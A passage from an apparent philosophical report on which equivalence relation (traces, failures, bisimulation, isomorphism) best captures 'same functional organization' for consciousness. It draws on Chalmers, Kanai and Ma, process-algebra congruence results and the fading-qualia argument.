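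Chalmers also gives a shorter argument for the same worry. Any two finite automata with the same input-output dependencies implement the same simpler automaton. If a system's cognitive properties come from the simplest automaton that can produce its behaviour, then systems that behave alike are cognitively alike. Canonical functionalism, thirty years later, accepts a very similar conclusion about experience. Chalmers treats the conclusion as a reason to stop describing minds by states without parts.

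In a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. A separate rule for each component gives its next value, which may depend on the inputs and on the current values of all the components. A physical system implements the automaton if it meets these conditions:

- Each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system.
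- The physical states of that region fall into types, which match the component's values one to one.
- The rules hold reliably for every combination of values, including combinations that never come up.

Each value corresponds to a type of physical state, so a chip may have trillions of microscopic states for each value. The rules are harder to satisfy, because the system has to respond correctly to every possible combination of values. Chalmers calculates that an automaton with 1,000 components and ten values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such combinations.

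A toy machine from Kanai and Ma is small enough to show how this excludes impostors. It has two binary registers, x and y, a binary input u, and the output x. Its rules are

x′ = y
y′ = x ⊕ u

where x ⊕ u is 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1. Each output therefore repeats the output of two steps earlier, flipped if the input at that earlier step was 1.

| State (x, y) | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
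|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose someone replaces the registers with two notebooks and writes every input into both. We can work out x from the first notebook and y from the second. This implements the four-state diagram but not the two-component automaton. On input 0, the next value of x must equal the current value of y, which might be 0 or 1. But the first notebook gains a 0 whatever the second one contains, so no way of reading x off the first notebook can be right in both cases. In an ordinary run the notebooks agree, so the fault appears only when someone alters one and not the other.

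Chalmers admits that a more elaborate false implementation would meet the requirement if every component copied the contents of all the components at each step, because each would then have the information it needs. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. A system that copied a brain's states this way would become larger than the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Although such a system is merely conceivable, Chalmers thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or some condition of causal relevance, and leaves the details open.

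Chalmers's condition that each component have its own region may be too strict in another way. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place and keeps a pointer to it, so the value has no region of its own. But if we drop the condition, we can define "x is 1" as "the whole system is in one of the following states", and any system that implements the four-state diagram then also implements the two-component automaton. We therefore still need to require that the components be independent in some sense, and Chalmers does not claim to have found the exact requirement.

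The requirement about components goes beyond isomorphism. Consider two pairs of binary switches that change at every tick of a clock:

```
counter        00 → 01 → 10 → 11 → 00     x′ = x ⊕ y     y′ = not y

crossed pair   00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00     x′ = y         y′ = not x
```

Both diagrams are loops of four states, so they are isomorphic. But the counter's y switch doesn't depend on the x switch, whereas in the crossed pair each switch depends only on the other, so no renaming of switches and values turns one set of rules into the other. By the same reasoning, the whole-brain states of two people could match one to one even if their neurons had quite different connections.

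Components also help with a difficult case for canonical functionalism, that of a completely paralysed man, who has only one canonical state if outputs are bodily movements. A combinatorial-state automaton doesn't need inputs or outputs, because the interaction of its components gives it plenty of structure. Chalmers suggests that a person with neither inputs nor outputs has a mind by implementing such an automaton.

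### Kanai and Ma's mechanism-enriched structure

Kanai and Ma stand by their theorem about canonical structures but now call the construction incomplete, because it gives a network with feedback the same structure as its unfolded feedforward copy or a sufficiently large lookup table. Many scientific theories hold that feedback, internal broadcasting or self-monitoring is important for consciousness, and such theories cannot be expressed in terms of a structure that leaves these features out.

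Their remedy is to ask what every part of the system would do under every disturbance. They consider three things: an intervention a, such as stimulating, damaging or clamping some part; a future course ω of inputs; and a set J of parts to read together. The role of a state x is the function

ρ(x)(a, ω, J) = the sequence of readings of J when the system runs from x under a and ω

Two states are equivalent if they give the same readings for all admissible a, ω and J. Merging equivalent reachable states produces the mechanism-enriched canonical structure, written MCan(P) for a system P. It differs from the earlier structure only in how much the interface contains.

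Kanai and Ma compare three versions of their toy machine. The first has two physical registers that it overwrites at each step. The second is an unfolded circuit with separate nodes x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁ and so on, each used once. The third is a table that lists the output for every input history. All three give the same outputs for as many steps as the unfolded circuit covers.

If an experimenter holds y at 1 in the register machine, with x starting at 0 and all inputs 0, the machine outputs 0, 1, 1, 1. If she sets the node y₀ to 1 in the circuit, it outputs 0, 1, 0, 1, because the later y-nodes are separate parts and still work as usual. She must also set y₁ to 1 to match the register machine's outputs in this case, and she must set every y-node to match them for all possible inputs. The table has no part that plays the role of y, and changing one of its entries affects only what it displays when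 it reaches that entry. Kanai and Ma conclude that neither the circuit nor the table has the register machine's mechanism-enriched structure.

This difference is real, but it depends on what counts as a single intervention. If a lever set all the y-nodes together, holding y at 1 would have a counterpart in the circuit. Kanai and Ma would presumably say that the lever acts on several parts and that the system's physical organization determines how many parts there are. That is plausible for registers but much less clear for brains, where a drug may alter millions of synapses at once. They also leave open whether having one lasting part in the role of y matters to consciousness. Their construction records the difference for use in theories on which it does matter.

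Including interventions as well as readings is sensible because the two notebooks supply the correct x and y at every step of every ordinary run. An observer who only takes readings would never detect them, but an experimenter who rewrites one notebook would do so at the next step.

### Realization and conditional preservation

Kanai and Ma use this wider interface to define when one system has the organization of another, a relation they call intrinsic causal-computational realization (ICCR). Roughly, a candidate system M realizes a conscious system B if we can divide the states of each into groups and match the groups, inputs, interventions and readings one to one, so that matching interventions on matching groups always have matching results. M must also include a counterpart to anything in B's body or surroundings that belongs to the target organization.

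To prevent relabelling tricks, the groups must be real causal distinctions within each system. Among other things, the current group, the intervention and the input must determine the next group. This condition excludes the coarse description that merged a person's rested and tired states but kept his settled answers apart, because hearing the question could lead from the merged group to either of two others. Kanai and Ma work out their theory only for deterministic systems with finitely many states, where the choice between traces and bisimulation doesn't arise.

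Their main result assumes that some property Q of P's experience depends only on P's intrinsic organization, K(P). That is, Q(P) = F(K(P)) for some function F that gives isomorphic organizations the same value. If M realizes B, then K(M) and K(B) are isomorphic, so Q(M) = Q(B).

Kanai and Ma say that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The substantive claim is the assumption that experience depends on organization of this kind, and the theorem gives no reason to believe it. The theorem does shift the burden of argument to anyone who claims that a simulated brain can't be conscious, just as simulated water isn't wet. They have to name some part of the brain's relevant organization that the simulation lacks, or else deny that experience depends on such organization.

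Noisy, changing brains can't be expected to realize an organization exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version. It assumes that for some constant L, the difference in experience between two systems is at most L times the difference in their organization. Two systems whose organizations differ by less than ε then differ in experience by less than Lε. This is only an outline of a result for now, because nobody has a measure for either kind of difference or a value for L.

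Like Chalmers's principle, the theory doesn't specify which grain to use. Several ways of dividing the same brain into groups may all meet the conditions, and Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them. Their conditional result still holds, since it applies to any grain once someone has chosen it, but a functionalist still can't tell which systems share an experience.

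### A stricter relation or more labels

Chalmers, and Kanai and Ma, make the comparison finer in different ways. Requiring the components to match imposes a stricter relation on the same visible actions. Adding internal readings keeps the relation but gives it more labels to compare. The second method can make the comparison surprisingly fine, as the four-state parity machine shows. Suppose we attach a lamp that is lit after an odd number of 0s.

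| State | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 | Output | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even | off |
| b | a | d | even | on |
| c | d | a | odd | off |
| d | c | b | odd | on |

Without the lamp, a merges with b and c with d, but the lamp makes all four states look different from the start, so none of them merge. We are still comparing complete behaviour, which now includes the lamp. We could not fit the two-state machine with a lamp that behaves the same way, because a 0 doesn't change that machine's state and so couldn't change its lamp.

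If every state has a reading of its own, the choice of relation stops mattering. Let P and Q be two systems in each of which no two reachable states share a reading, and treat a reading as an action that leaves the state unchanged. If P and Q have the same traces, they are isomorphic:

1. Any reading that can come up in P can also come up in Q, and vice versa. Since only one reachable state in each system gives that reading, pairing states with the same reading matches the reachable states one to one.
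2. The starting states are partners, because the reading available before any action is the same in both.
3. If P can go from s to t by an action a, then P has a trace that ends with the reading of s, then a, then the reading of t. Q has this trace too, so Q can go from the partner of s to the partner of t by a. The same holds in the other direction.

Bisimilar systems have the same traces, so under these conditions they are also isomorphic. Isomorphic systems with matching readings are always bisimilar. All the relations on the scale from traces to isomorphism then coincide, and the proof doesn't assume determinism. For example, a.(b+c) and a.b + a.c have the same traces only while their states are hidden. Once each state has its own reading, a.b + a.c has two possible readings after a, while a.(b+c) has only one. Both systems need distinct readings, because a one-state loop and a two-state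 loop are bisimilar but not isomorphic if all their states look the same.

A behaviourist who records every neuron could therefore require as much as a functionalist who demands isomorphism. We learn very little from the claim that bisimulation, or isomorphism, is the right standard for sameness of experience until we know the interface.

Reading each component separately also goes some way towards meeting Chalmers's requirement. The counter and the crossed pair match if we have only a reading for each whole state and can choose which readings correspond. They no longer match if we read each switch separately, because the counter's y switch changes at every tick and neither switch in the crossed pair does. In general, if the component readings of two systems correspond one to one, the readings together identify each whole state, and the resulting isomorphism pairs components as well as states.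 Interventions then cover the combinations of values that never arise in an ordinary run. The two approaches agree in this way because of how they are defined, provided we already know what the components are.

Comparing a brain with a chip also requires deciding which electrode in one corresponds to which probe in the other, because a voltage in a neuron and a voltage in a transistor are different readings. Kanai and Ma allow any one-to-one pairing that preserves the results of interventions. Someone who believes that the neuron's chemistry matters will reject a pairing that ignores it, and the definitions of bisimulation and isomorphism cannot settle that disagreement.

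### Integrated information theory and the levels of grain

Integrated information theory holds that even systems with isomorphic state graphs can differ in experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, citing Jake Hanson and Sara Walker (2019) among others, explains that two systems may go through the same whole-system transitions while their parts interact very differently, and that the theory ties experience to the causal powers of the parts and their combinations. For instance, influence between the counter's two switches runs in only one direction, which is not enough for integration on this theory, while in the crossed pair it runs both ways. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a toy model of a standard computer that simulates a small integrated system. The computer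 reproduced the system's function but not its cause-effect structure, so by the theory's standard it would not have the same experience. Kanai and Ma reply that this analysis takes pieces of hardware as the units and relies on the theory's exclusion postulate, which says that a system is conscious at only one grain. Without that postulate, the simulation might support an experience at its own, coarser grain. Chalmers's requirement already separates the counter from the crossed pair, so a functionalist can agree that wiring matters and still dispute which units the theory should count.

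Grain is also the organizing idea of *From cacophony to hierarchy*, in which Shamil Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as critical. They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What two systems would have to share |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | what they do |
| Computational | the computations behind what they do |
| Intrinsic causal-structural | how their parts physically affect one another |
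| Organismic | the organization of a whole living body |
| Organism-environment | the body's organization together with its dealings with its surroundings |

The descriptions in the right-hand column interpret the levels in terms of matching systems. The levels correspond only partly to the process equivalences. Van Glabbeek's spectrum keeps the visible actions fixed and varies how strictly two systems must match. The levels in this table differ mostly in what the description of a system includes, and the last two expand the system to include a body or its surroundings. A functionalist who picked any row would still have to choose an equivalence within it, from traces to isomorphism.

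Chandaria and colleagues also combine the levels in a Bayesian model, which averages the probability that a system is conscious across levels, weighting each level by how likely someone thinks it is to be the critical one. Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of being conscious if behaviour is critical and no chance if the living body is. Someone who gives those two levels weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.63, and someone who reverses the weights gets 0.27, although they agree about everything the system does. In the illustrative assessments of current language models in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the figures run from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn against treating this as an empirically established range for the probability of consciousness, since it shows only how sensitive the model is to its assumptions. They add that the figures depend as much on the weights as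 on how one reads the evidence. The figures therefore give a fair idea of how much an answer about a particular system depends on the unresolved choice of grain.

### Idle differences

The usual objection to views at the fine end of the scale is that they treat differences that have no effect as mental differences. The four-state parity machine is not isomorphic to the two-state one because it also counts the 0s, even though that count never affects its output. Adding labels can cause the same problem. Two machines from the same production line no longer match if the interface includes a serial number stamped inside each case.

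If the functionalist claims only that isomorphism is sufficient for the same experience, idle differences don't count against the view, but the principle rarely applies. No two people have brains that match neuron for neuron, and one person's brain probably doesn't match itself from one day to the next, so the principle would never imply that two people see the same red. If the functionalist claims that isomorphism is also necessary, the principle does apply to brains that differ, but it implausibly implies that losing a disconnected neuron changes what someone feels.

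Kanai and Ma try to exclude idle parts, in reply to Tim Maudlin's thought experiment about Olympia, a machine that goes through a single fixed run of a computation. Olympia has extra machinery attached that would have handled other inputs, but it never moves. If consciousness requires the right responses to inputs that never come, Olympia seems to be conscious because of parts that do nothing. Kanai and Ma answer that a part counts only if it is active in producing the system's current state. The register y in their toy machine passes this test because the machine reads and overwrites it at every step.

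The answer is only partly successful. Their formal conditions require groups of states to respond lawfully to interventions but don't depend on which run actually happens, and a backup that starts whenever something fails does respond lawfully. If we also require activity on the actual run, whether a part counts may change from day to day with the inputs. The parity machine's count of the 0s raises another problem, because it is active in every run that contains a 0 but makes no difference to the output. To exclude it, a functionalist would need to say that internal activity counts only if it eventually affects the system's output, which would be a return to the coarse view.

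A finer interface doesn't solve the problem of testing either. An experimenter with enough electrodes could distinguish a brain from its unfolded copy, but she would still need an independent way to know whether the difference affects experience. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that many theories based on causal structure fail to be both falsifiable and non-trivial. He makes the same objection to theories based on function, so it doesn't favour either end of the scale.

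### Whether "the same algorithm" has one meaning

A functionalist might hope to ignore idle detail by requiring two systems to run the same algorithm, a requirement that seems to fall naturally between matching behaviour and matching wiring. However, programmers might disagree about whether two systems meet it. Kanai and Ma's toy machine, for example, moves values between registers. Another version could leave two bits where they are and use a third as a pointer to the current one. At each step, it would output the current bit, flip that bit if the input is 1, and move the pointer to the other bit. Its outputs would always match the original's, but it would have three components instead of two and eight states instead of four. It could be described as the same algorithm with a pointer added or as a different algorithm for the same task.

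In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich (2009) argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures when two programs express the same algorithm. If they are right, a functionalist who defines organization as "the algorithm" has not yet chosen a standard for when two systems have the same organization. But their doubts concern our ordinary notion of an algorithm, and experience may depend on some exact relation that programmers have no use for.

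Requiring only that algorithms be similar enough would not give an equivalence relation, because similarity is not transitive. The first and last systems in a row may be far apart even if each is close enough to its neighbour. Kanai and Ma's approximate result has the same limitation. In a chain of 1,000 systems that each differ from the next by less than ε, it guarantees only that the experiences at the two ends differ by less than 999Lε.

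## What replacing a part shows about the right equivalence

Chalmers's main argument for organizational invariance also uses a chain of slightly different systems, but he requires every system in it to have exactly the same functional organization. The systems differ only in which parts have been replaced, so the argument may show how closely a replacement has to match the original.

### The fading-qualia argument

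Chalmers begins by assuming what he wants to refute, that a silicon system called Robot has exactly his functional organization and no experience at all. He then imagines a chain of systems that leads from himself to Robot. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.)

1. A silicon chip takes over the job of one neuron. Tiny transducers turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones and turn its results back again.
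2. A second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so only the outer edge of the silicon needs transducers. The silicon region grows until no neurons are left.
3. Every system in the chain has the same functional organization. At a basketball game, each would admire the bright red uniforms and complain of the same throbbing headache.
4. The first system is conscious and the last, by assumption, isn't. Experience must therefore either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
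5. If it vanishes, a whole field of experience depends on one neuron, or even on a few molecules inside it. The laws of nature would then contain a jump unlike any we know of.
6. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the chain, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees tepid pink where he reports bright red and feels a twinge where he reports a throbbing headache. Joe reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
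7. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers calls this a plausibility argument, not a proof. He denies that it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. He accepts that experience might fade gradually, and he rejects the intermediate cases only because of what Joe would have to be like. John Searle had imagined those cases differently, with a patient who notices that he is going blind while his voice calmly reports a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could implement this new belief, since the remaining neurons are doing what they always did.

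If the argument works, it shows that Robot is conscious, but Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second thought experiment, "dancing qualia". If experience changed from red to blue along the chain, two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts would have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth in his own head, with a switch between it and the original neurons. As someone flipped the switch back and forth, his experience would alternate between the two colours while he looked straight at an apple, yet he would notice nothing. He once thought this was the stronger argument, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers the first.

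### From equivalent parts to equivalent wholes

Chalmers says that as long as the chip has "the right input/output function", the replacement does not change the system's functional organization. He is drawing a conclusion about the whole system from a fact about one part, and not every equivalence permits that inference.

Computer scientists call an equivalence a congruence if replacing a part with an equivalent one leaves the whole system equivalent to the original. Let a context C[·] be a larger system with a gap for one part. An equivalence ~ is a congruence for a set of contexts if p ~ q implies C[p] ~ C[q] for every context in the set. Because ~ is transitive, the system remains equivalent to the original even after a series of such replacements. No one seems to have connected congruence with fading qualia in print, so the connection is an inference from the definitions.

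Completed trace equivalence fails the test. The processes a.(b+c) and a.b + a.c have the same completed traces, ab and ac. Each can be combined with a partner that offers only a and then b, so that the pair can perform an action only when both members can. The partner's states are k0, k1 and k2, and the two combinations are as follows.

```
a.(b+c) with partner      (p0,k0) –a→ (p1,k1)     (p1,k1) –b→ (p2,k2)

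a.b + a.c with partner    (q0,k0) –a→ (q1,k1)     (q1,k1) –b→ (q3,k2)
                          (q0,k0) –a→ (q2,k1)
```

The state (q2,k1) has no outgoing transitions, because q2 can perform only c and the partner can perform only b. The first combination therefore behaves like a.b, while the second behaves like a.b + a and can deadlock after a. A technician who tested the two parts in isolation and compared only their completed runs would accept one as a replacement for the other, and the larger system would then sometimes deadlock.

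Plain trace equivalence is a congruence for this way of combining parts, since the combined system has exactly the traces its parts share. But it doesn't depend on whether a system can deadlock, so by this standard the second part would also be an acceptable replacement, and the system that freezes would count as unchanged.

### The loosest equivalences that survive replacement

Someone who wants replacement to preserve completed traces needs a stricter relation between parts than completed-trace equivalence. Call p and q interchangeable if C[p] and C[q] have the same completed traces for every context C in some chosen set. If the set includes the empty context and every composition of its members, interchangeability is the coarsest (least strict) congruence for those contexts that respects completed traces.

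Van Glabbeek proves that it is failures equivalence when contexts can only run parts side by side in the way just described. The proof has two halves:

- A combination can refuse the set X after σ exactly when X is the union of a set that one member can refuse after σ and a set that the other can. The failures of the members therefore determine the failures of the combination, so failures equivalence is a congruence.
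- Suppose that (σ, X) is a failure of p but not of q. Build a partner that performs σ and then offers a choice among the actions in X. It can deadlock with p after σ but never with q, so no looser relation would do.

For a.b + a.c and a.(b+c), which differ on the failure (a, {b}), this recipe yields the partner a.b used above.

More powerful contexts expose more differences between parts. Computer scientists classify contexts by format, a restriction on the rules for how a system's moves depend on the moves of its parts.

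| What a context can do | Coarsest congruence that respects completed traces |
|---|---|
| Run parts side by side, block actions and rename them, as in Hoare's language CSP | failures equivalence |
| Also copy a part in mid-run and react to what it cannot do (the GSOS format) | ready simulation equivalence |
| Copy a part and look several steps ahead, but without rules that require an inability (the pure tyft/tyxt format) | 2-nested simulation equivalence |

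*Bisimulation Can’t Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) proves the GSOS result, using "trace" for what this report calls a completed trace. *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence* (Groote and Vaandrager, 1992) proves the result in the last row for processes in which each trace leads to only finitely many states. Groote and Vaandrager also found that GSOS contexts separate the same processes even without the rules about inability. A 2-nested simulation relates two states only if each can also simulate the other, and the resulting equivalence lies strictly between ready simulation and bisimulation. *Full Abstraction in Structural Operational Semantics* (1993) gives such results for several formats, starting from either plain or completed traces.

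Van Glabbeek's survey agrees with the table, though it describes the GSOS result as starting from plain traces. The two descriptions are consistent because a GSOS context can perform a visible action when the part inside it is stuck, so the deadlock shows up in the plain traces. The survey also states that failures equivalence is a congruence for every language in the de Simone format, a broad class that includes CSP, so the first row doesn't depend on the details of CSP.

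None of these rows reaches bisimulation. Bloom and colleagues show that a.(b.c + b.d) and a.(b.c + b.d) + a.b.c are interchangeable in every GSOS context although they are not bisimilar, and they conclude that bisimulation makes too many distinctions. A functionalist who defines a part's role by what it contributes to larger systems, and who also wants bisimulation as her standard, would have to explain why a difference matters when it could not affect any such system. She could partly answer with van Glabbeek's advice to engineers that bisimulation is a safe choice when nobody knows what surroundings a part will end up in.

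Brains may need something between the first two rows. Once a context has time-outs, so that it can do something else if nothing happens for a while, failures equivalence stops being a congruence. Van Glabbeek (2020), in *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, proves that failure trace equivalence, which also compares refusals in the middle of a run, is then the right replacement. The pair that readiness failed to separate shows why:

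```
P = a.(b + c.d) + a.(f + c.e)
Q = a.(b + c.e) + a.(f + c.d)
```

Suppose the context performs a and then offers b. If nothing takes b in time, it offers c and then e. With P, the interaction always finishes, because the branch that refuses b can perform c and then e. With Q, the branch that refuses b can only perform d after c, so the system gets stuck. A nervous system that can react when a signal fails to arrive is a context of this kind.

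### Sameness that includes what a system may refuse

Failures equivalence can naturally be read as the philosophical view that two parts play the same role if they can do the same things and may refuse the same things when their surroundings limit their options. A mind's organization then includes what it may be unable to do as well as what it can do. In the earlier example, an undecided person and one who had settled on an answer differed only when a box was missing from the form.

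Functionalists also have a principled reason to go beyond completed traces. They define a mental state by its place in a larger system, so they should want replacing a part with an equivalent one to leave the whole system equivalent to what it was. Completed trace equivalence doesn't guarantee this, and failures equivalence is the coarsest refinement of it that does, at least for contexts that offer and withhold actions.

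The same reading explains which inner differences can be ignored. Adding the undecided branch a.(b+c) to a.b + a.c adds no new refusals, so no CSP-style surroundings can depend on it. If that branch belonged to a small part of a brain, a functionalist could reasonably say that it contributes nothing to the person's mind. This is harder to say when the undecided system is the whole person, because her indecision seems to matter to her even if her surroundings can't depend on it.

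The reading's weak point is its model of how parts communicate. In the deadlock example, b happens only if both sides accept it. A neuron can fire whether or not its neighbours are ready, and it cannot block an incoming spike, though it may fail to respond. If every part accepts every signal at all times, nothing in the brain corresponds to the partner that offers only b. Failures equivalence is therefore better suited to people filling in forms, or to programs that wait for each other, than to single neurons.

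### One brain is not every context

A congruence guarantees that a replacement works in every context of a given kind, but a chip in Chalmers's head only has to work with the rest of his brain. If the rest of his brain never sends a certain combination of signals, the chip's response to that combination doesn't matter. A part described by a.b + a.c could replace one described by a.(b+c) if the neighbouring parts always accept both b and c.

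However, matching in one context is not enough for the whole chain. If a tiny "brain" has two parts that must agree on every action, and each part behaves like a.b, the whole also behaves like a.b.

| First part | Second part | The two together |
|---|---|---|
| a.b | a.b | a.b |
| a.(b+c) | a.b | a.b |
| a.b | a.(b+c) | a.b |
| a.(b+c) | a.(b+c) | a.(b+c) |

Either replacement is harmless on its own, because the original part next to it never allows c. With both in place, the system can do c, which it could never do before. Each chip in Chalmers's chain must therefore work beside any chips already installed as well as beside neurons. The brain also learns, so the connections around a chip will change after the operation.

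The argument therefore requires the replacement to work in every mixture of neurons and chips along the chain, and in every state those mixtures could reach. This is weaker than requiring a congruence for all contexts, but stronger than requiring a match in the original brain. If the neuron is deterministic, a chip with exactly the same input-output function meets this condition in any surroundings.

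### Deterministic parts and a mixed standard

For deterministic parts, the choice among failures, ready simulation and bisimulation equivalence makes no difference, and the inner workings of the chip can be completely different from those of the neuron it replaces. A chip with two internal states, or a small lookup table, could replace a neuron that tracked parity with four.

In their first theory, Kanai and Ma compared complete behaviour only once, at the boundary of the whole individual. Each of Chalmers's chips passes the same comparison at the boundary of the neuron it replaces.

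The argument therefore supports a mixed standard. Write N[p₁, …, pₙ] for a system in which the wiring N connects the parts p₁ to pₙ. Then N[p₁, …, pₙ] and N[q₁, …, qₙ] have the same organization if

pᵢ ~ qᵢ for every i

where ~ is equality of complete input-output behaviour. The connections between parts must be the same, but the parts need match only behaviourally. This standard is stricter than comparing whole systems at their outer boundary, because two systems can behave alike with quite different wiring. It is looser than isomorphism, because it ignores the number of states inside each part.

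Chalmers's definition of functional organization is slightly stricter because it fixes the number of states of each component. On that definition, a two-state chip does not have the organization of a four-state neuron, even though it passes his test for a replacement. He could answer that a two-state description of this neuron is detailed enough to determine the person's behaviour. But then the boundary behaviour of the parts is what matters, as the mixed standard requires.

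Noisy parts are harder to replace, as the dancing qualia thought experiment shows. Chalmers suggests keeping the inputs of both circuits connected at all times, so that the backup's state changes along with the original's. But if the circuits are nondeterministic and both fit a.b + a.c, one may settle on b and the other on c after the same signal a. Flipping the switch at that moment changes what the person does next. So even isomorphic circuits are safe to switch only when they are in corresponding states. Chalmers includes this condition in his definition of functional isomorphs, but equal inputs alone don't guarantee it when the circuits are nondeterministic.

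### How large a part may be

The mixed standard doesn't specify where one part ends and another begins. If the parts are molecules, it requires something close to a physical duplicate. If the whole brain counts as one part, its internal wiring no longer matters and the standard becomes canonical functionalism. Chalmers usually speaks of neurons, but he allows replacements inside a neuron, and the switch in the dancing-qualia case controls up to a tenth of the brain at once. Mogensen notes that replacing larger pieces could also preserve a person's behavioural capacities.

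Requiring small steps doesn't fix the size of a part either. Suppose a device replaces one neuron, then absorbs the others one at a time, as in Chalmers's chain. At every stage it reproduces the joint input-output behaviour of the neurons it has absorbed, without tracking what each would have been doing, so the person's behaviour never changes. At the end, a single device connects the sensory nerves to the motor nerves, and it need only share the original brain's input-output behaviour. If the fading-qualia argument applied to this chain, it would support the view that complete behaviour is enough for consciousness.

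Chalmers describes a similar chain in which tiny people replace the neurons and then take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work. But they keep written records of the state of each component, which preserve the original organization. He would probably say that the growing device destroys this organization, and that beliefs disappear along with experience. If so, the middle of the chain need not include a rational person who is wrong about his own experience.

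That reply is consistent, but it assumes that beliefs depend on internal structure at some particular grain. A functionalist who hoped to learn the right grain from the argument would have to assume it first.

Physical limits rule out huge lookup tables, but not compact circuits with unfamiliar wiring, such as the feedforward hearing implant imagined by Doerig and colleagues. The mixed standard implies that the patient's experience of drizzle is unchanged if her sound-processing areas count as one part, but it implies nothing about her experience if each neuron counts as a part.

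### Whether experience could fade unnoticed

Critics deny that Chalmers has shown fading or dancing qualia to be impossible in the actual world. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, considers a replacement that does not change what passes from the back of the brain to the front. He does not find it at all absurd that introspection would then miss a real change in experience.

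The reasoning about congruence strengthens this reply. If a replacement part matches the original at its boundary, the rest of the brain cannot detect the replacement. If introspection takes place in the rest of the brain, it cannot detect the replacement either, whatever has happened to experience. Chalmers says that if someone performed the switching experiment on him, he would report a constant red and the evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But the way the circuit was chosen guarantees that report whether or not his experience changes, so the report is no evidence that his experience stays the same.

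Chalmers's best answer is that this doubt also applies to ordinary brains. The molecules in a normal brain change constantly while its functional organization stays roughly the same. If experience could depend on such details without our noticing, the colours we experience might be switching back and forth now. Most people reject that idea because they assume they would notice a large change in their experience, but the critic can no longer assume this in general. She can still say that introspection is reliable in ordinary brains and untested in half-silicon ones. Anyone who distrusts Robot's reports would also need a reason to trust Joe's.

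Chalmers insists that Joe is rational and suffers from no "functional pathology", unlike patients who are blind and deny it. Mogensen reports Block's objection that the processes Joe uses to examine his experience are going badly wrong, which looks like a pathology. To say that Joe must be healthy because he shares a healthy person's functional organization would assume what is in dispute. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs clearer assumptions about introspection, though he expects someone may be able to supply them.

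His own reply avoids faded experience. Suppose that a vivid experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neural tissue can make up a brain. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether the thing that has it is still a brain. In the middle of the chain, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and definitely false that he has any other, such as an experience of tepid pink. Experience does not vanish suddenly either, because there is no step at which it is true that one system has the experience and the next lacks it.

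Mogensen's argument depends on two disputed assumptions, that the boundary of consciousness is vague and that experience belongs to brain-wide patterns of activity. We would also have to accept that there may be no fact about whether Joe feels anything, which many people will find as strange as Joe's being wrong about his headache. But the argument does add a third possibility to Chalmers's choice between fading and vanishing. If Mogensen is right, a system that matches every neuron at its boundary and preserves all the wiring might still have no experience.

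## Whether silent internal steps may be ignored

A chip that replaces a neuron may need thousands of internal steps to compute a response that the neuron produces in one. If each step in the chip had to match exactly one step in the neuron, and vice versa, the two would not count as equivalent, however good the chip's responses were. Computer scientists avoid this problem by labelling hidden steps τ and letting the comparison skip them. According to *Recharting the Weak Silent-Step Spectrum*, virtually all applications of the theory of concurrent systems use equivalences that allow for such differences in internal activity. Functionalists have a similar reason to want these equivalences. But a person's private thinking is also internal activity, so a relation that skips the chip's internal steps might skip the person's thoughts too.

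### Weak and branching bisimulation

Write p ⇒ q if p can become q by any number of silent steps, including none. A relation R is a weak bisimulation if, whenever p R q:

- for every silent step p –τ→ p′ there is a q′ such that q ⇒ q′ and p′ R q′;
- for every visible step p –a→ p′ there are states such that q ⇒ q₁ –a→ q₂ ⇒ q′ and p′ R q′; and
- the same holds with p and q exchanged.

This definition sets no condition on q₁ and q₂, the states just before and just after the visible step. Van Glabbeek and Weijland introduced branching bisimulation to take account of what a process could have done in the states it passes through silently. A relation R is a branching bisimulation if, whenever p R q and p –α→ p′, where α may be visible or silent, one of these holds:

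- α is τ and p′ R q; or
- q ⇒ q₁ –α→ q′, with p R q₁ and p′ R q′.

Again, the same must hold with p and q exchanged. The partner may still take silent steps first, but the state from which it makes the matching move must match p, and the state it reaches by that move must match p′ without further silent steps.

Two processes from *Branching Time and Abstraction* show the difference. As before, *a* stands for hearing a question, *b* for answering yes and *c* for answering no.

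```
a.(τ.b+c)          p0 –a→ p1     p1 –τ→ p2     p2 –b→ p4
                                 p1 –c→ p3

a.(τ.b+c) + a.b    q0 –a→ q1     q1 –τ→ q2     q2 –b→ q4
                                 q1 –c→ q3
                   q0 –a→ q5     q5 –b→ q6
```

Someone who fits the smaller process hears the question and can then either say no or silently decide to say yes. Someone who fits the larger process can do the same, but hearing the question may instead commit him at once to saying yes.

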